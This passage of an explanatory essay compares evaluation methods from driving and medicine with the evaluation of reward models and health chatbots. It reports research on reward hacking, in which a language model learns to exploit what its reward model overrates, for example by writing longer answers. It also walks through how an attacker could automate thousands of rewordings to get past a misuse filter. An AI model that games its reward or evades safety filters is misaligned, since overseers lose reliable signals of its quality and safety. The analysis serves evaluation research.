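| False alarms | 200 | 50 | 900 | 0 |
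| Patients classified correctly | 79% | 92% | 10% | 90% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0.004 | 0.049 | −0.286 | 0 |

Test A is slightly better than test B at a threshold of 10% and much worse at 30%, with test B becoming the better one at about 12%. Judged by the share of patients classified correctly, test B is better at every threshold, and treating nobody is also better than using test A.

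Patients differ in how much they fear the disease and the treatment, so a decision curve plots net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues end the range at 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a cancer risk above 20% before agreeing to a biopsy. If one test has the highest net benefit across the range, doctors can adopt it without agreeing on a threshold.

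Net benefit also detects wrongly scaled predictions, which ranking scores miss. Medical researchers often report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random ill patient than for a random healthy one. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and decline a biopsy. Dividing all of a detector's confidence scores by ten wouldn't change its mAP either, but none of its detections would then reach the 0.35 minimum that Autoware sets for its default lidar detector.

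*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the statistics of that method, describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models. The model with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) predicted risks that were somewhat off, so a doctor couldn't choose between the models on AUC alone.

Medicine has adopted net benefit far more widely than the car industry has adopted PKL. Editorials in leading journals recommend it, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a PubMed search returned more than 3,400 results for 2022. Net benefit hasn't replaced the older scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting a measure such as net benefit alongside the AUC and a check on whether the predicted risks are right.

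It probably succeeded partly because it needs no equivalent of a planner. A doctor choosing between two options can express all the relevant preferences as one number, and a graph can cover every plausible value of that number. With only two actions, net benefit and decision regret rank tests in the same order. An emergency braking system that only decides whether to brake could use the net benefit formula almost unchanged, but a planner that chooses among thousands of paths could not.

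The formula does assume that whoever receives the result acts on it as the threshold dictates.

### Medical advice from language models

People often don't act on advice that way. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK participants descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and which of five actions to take, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Participants either consulted one of three language models or, in the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

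The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone names one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Someone mentions one in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| **Right action** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
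| Participant's final answer | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used a language model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

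Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did.

They also replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time, and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. The simulated patients were a poor stand-in for real users, a role like that of PKL's planner, which stands in for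 the car's own.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario, without the worry or physical sensations of real illness. The study also ran between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A model that asked better follow-up questions might recover much of what patients leave out. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. The exact percentages are therefore out of date, but the study is still good evidence that a model's score when tested alone can be far from what its users achieve with it.

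### Reward models

The closest parallel to a detector and a planner is in the training of language models. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's mistakes reach the public only through the language model it helped to train.

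Developers usually grade reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. RewardBench is the best-known test of this kind. The alternative is to train a language model with each reward model and compare the resulting language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes that process as expensive and noisy. Testing a detector in simulation has similar drawbacks.

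Reward models also have a simpler use, called *best-of-N sampling*, which involves no training. The language model writes several answers to a question, and the reward model picks one.

Accuracy predicts success at this simpler task fairly well. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models of varying quality by reversing different shares of the human choices in their training data, then used each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling, but only 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different language models.

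In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap. Across 113 reward models, scores on their harder version of RewardBench correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model.

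In best-of-N sampling, the reward model scores a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning its scores change what the language model writes next. This resembles the difference between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the language model moves towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a small reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with one ten times the size kept their length stable. How susceptible a reward model was to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score.

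*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A language model trained with the first kept improving, while a copy trained with the second got sharply worse even though its reward kept rising. The second reward model had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 37% of its correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 20% for the first.

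This is only one pair, so it can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the match, which may favour reward models that reason as it does.

A more accurate reward model can also be worse for training a language model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. To test this, they took the scores they treated as the truth and moved them closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy, but the language model improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answers correctly.

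Across the six reward models in that experiment, accuracy on the language model's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the language model's improvement after one pass through the data. The spread of the reward models' scores correlated at 0.83, and an average of spread and accuracy at 0.94. The negative correlation isn't typical, because the team deliberately included an accurate but unhelpful reward model. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy helps prevent reward hacking, which matters more the longer training lasts.

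### A planning-aware score for reward models

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) built the equivalent of a planning-aware metric in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Training generally raises the probability of answers that score above the language model's current average and lowers the rest. If a bad answer wrongly outranks a good one but still scores below average, training is unlikely to make it more probable, so the error probably does little harm. Their metric, *harm-aware accuracy*, therefore doesn't penalise a wrong ranking when all the worse answers in the comparison score below average.

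Some errors in a reward model even help train the language model. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model is much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. With correct scores, it learns to write the mediocre answer almost every time and takes very long to switch to the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the language model learns to write the best answer without this delay.

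The team trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores harmless errors, usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Tran and colleagues found a similarly limited improvement in driving when they counted prediction errors only for road users who might affect the plan.

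| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | How well accuracy predicted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-N | 113 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 10 | Rank correlation of 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 10 | Rank correlation of 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 17 | Identified only the weak ones |
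| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | Rank correlation below 0.4 |

Most of these experiments are limited because they treat another reward model's scores as the truth. Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues all did this because asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Their results show how well one model's scores predict another's, but human judgement might differ from both. Shang and colleagues did find similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers instead.

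Accuracy is also least useful for comparing the best models, which is where developers most need it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower quality in the language models trained with them. NDS may have the same limitation when comparing good detectors.

### What carries over from driving

An evaluator should first identify who or what will use the output. The better forecaster for the council depended on the cost of gritting, and doctors with different thresholds needed different tests. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. A public benchmark has no single user, but it can show results for a range of users, as a decision curve does. A detection benchmark could plot each detector's score against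 the number of needless stops considered as bad as one missed pedestrian.

The component and its user also need to be tested together. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Testing only the AI would not have revealed this. Simulated users make such tests cheaper, but only a comparison with real users can show whether the simulation is accurate.

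Persistent errors should count more than intermittent ones. Ten misses in a row by a detector can be fatal even when ten scattered misses would be harmless. A similar difference matters for reward models, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure it. Suppose two reward models each rank 75% of pairs correctly, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them whenever the worse answer is longer. The random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while the others consistently push the language model toward longer answers, so it learns to ramble.

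Evaluators should also report the threshold at which a component will operate and how common its target is. Suppose a filter screens a million messages to a chatbot, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter then blocks about 10,000 harmless messages, or 111 for each dangerous one it stops, even though these rates sound good. By net benefit, it is worth using only if letting a dangerous message through is more than 111 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be the case if the filter screens for requests for help with a weapon, but probably not if it screens for rude jokes.

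Any score that stands in for real outcomes needs to be checked against them, even if it was designed with the use in mind. RewardBench 2 is more informative than most benchmarks because its designers made this check and reported where the score stopped predicting outcomes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with results in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning than those of other benchmarks. A benchmark that resembles the intended use probably has an advantage, but the evidence for this one comes from the team that built it.

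Finally, a component needs a new test when its use changes. Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow the recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard, starting from their own language model, rather than download that reward model. Smaller changes can matter too. Wen and colleagues found that rewording the test questions steadily weakened the link between accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. Offering patients a chatbot that was tested with doctors is a much bigger change than rewording questions.

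### Where the comparison with a car breaks down

These lessons are easiest to apply to a component like a car's detector, and few other components are as convenient to test. The detector feeds one planner, which the manufacturer controls and can run as often as it likes. The effects of an error appear within seconds, and nearly everyone agrees that a collision is bad.

| Component | What uses its output | When the harm appears | Does the user seek out its errors? |
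|---|---|---|---|
| Car's detector | One planner | Within seconds | No |
| Diagnostic test | Doctors and patients | Months or years later | No |
| Reward model | A training algorithm | During or after training | Yes, without intent |
| Health chatbot | The public | Hours to years later | Rarely |
| Filter against misuse | Ordinary users and attackers | Often never traced | Yes, deliberately |

The last column makes the most difference. A detector's average error rate is informative because the planner doesn't search for situations in which the detector fails, whereas an attacker does search for a filter's failures. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, and each rewording has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through. An attacker who uses a program to try 5,000 rewordings will succeed more than 99% of the time. The attacker can then publish the wording that worked,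 so everyone else needs only one attempt. The filter's average accuracy hardly changes until many people start using that wording.

Reinforcement learning unintentionally puts similar pressure on a reward model, because the language model can learn what the reward model overrates. The language model has no chance to learn this during best-of-N sampling, which may be why a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of that method much better than those of reinforcement learning.

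A general-purpose language model combines these difficulties. Millions of people use it for purposes its developer never considered, and they change what they do as they learn what works. Some of the harm is impossible to trace back to the model. No single test with one kind of user could represent all the ways people use it.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes little sense to call a model safe or unsafe without specifying how and where people will use it.

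Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link and tricks them into opening it. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, since the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

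They recommend putting most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, where the attack takes place. They also want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The reasoning is close to that behind planning-aware metrics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse images, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They also exclude people's reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think studying models makes sense. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger there than they claim, because the models' medical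 knowledge was such a poor predictor of how well their users did.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that developers should make some safety changes in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how people use it. Cullen thinks choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

There are two reasons to keep testing models on their own. First, some capabilities are dangerous in most settings where a model might operate. If a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, its developer could tell that someone could misuse it without knowing which customer would. Second, a developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't take them back.

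Narayanan and Kapoor's position is compatible with much of this. They want *red teaming*, in which testers try to misuse a model, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. One of their examples is a model that can run a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the evidence. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it can't fix. They and Cullen could therefore agree on many of the tests and still disagree about the response. If a model is good at hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly strengthen the defences of the systems it might attack, while Cullen's position also allows changing the model.

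Parts of the 2024 argument also depend on what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor played down the danger of models giving out information about pathogens because the information was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. That argument weakens as models get better at helping with the laboratory work. Their point about missing context also weakens when a model acts as an agent. A model that writes the phishing email, builds the linked web page and sends the message has all the context it needs to recognise the fraud. An attacker could still hide the purpose by dividing the job among several models, so defences outside the model would remain necessary.

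In Antonante and colleagues' driving scenarios, the method that assumed everyone was trying to collide raised an alarm almost every time, which made it useless as a warning. Similarly, a developer who treated every user as an attacker would end up with a model that refuses ordinary requests, such as writing emails. Testing a model against its worst possible user helps developers decide how much protection a release needs, but it is little help in estimating how often harm will occur.

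The methods from driving therefore transfer best when an evaluator can identify the user, reproduce how that user behaves and see the harm soon enough to count it. The developer of a general-purpose model can meet these conditions for particular uses, such as medical advice, by testing with the people concerned. For uses nobody has foreseen, the developer must rely on capability tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor note that monitoring is easier than judging requests one at a time, because an account's history may contain hundreds of requests. But monitoring is possible only while the developer or another company runs the model, and it detects some harms only after they have happened.
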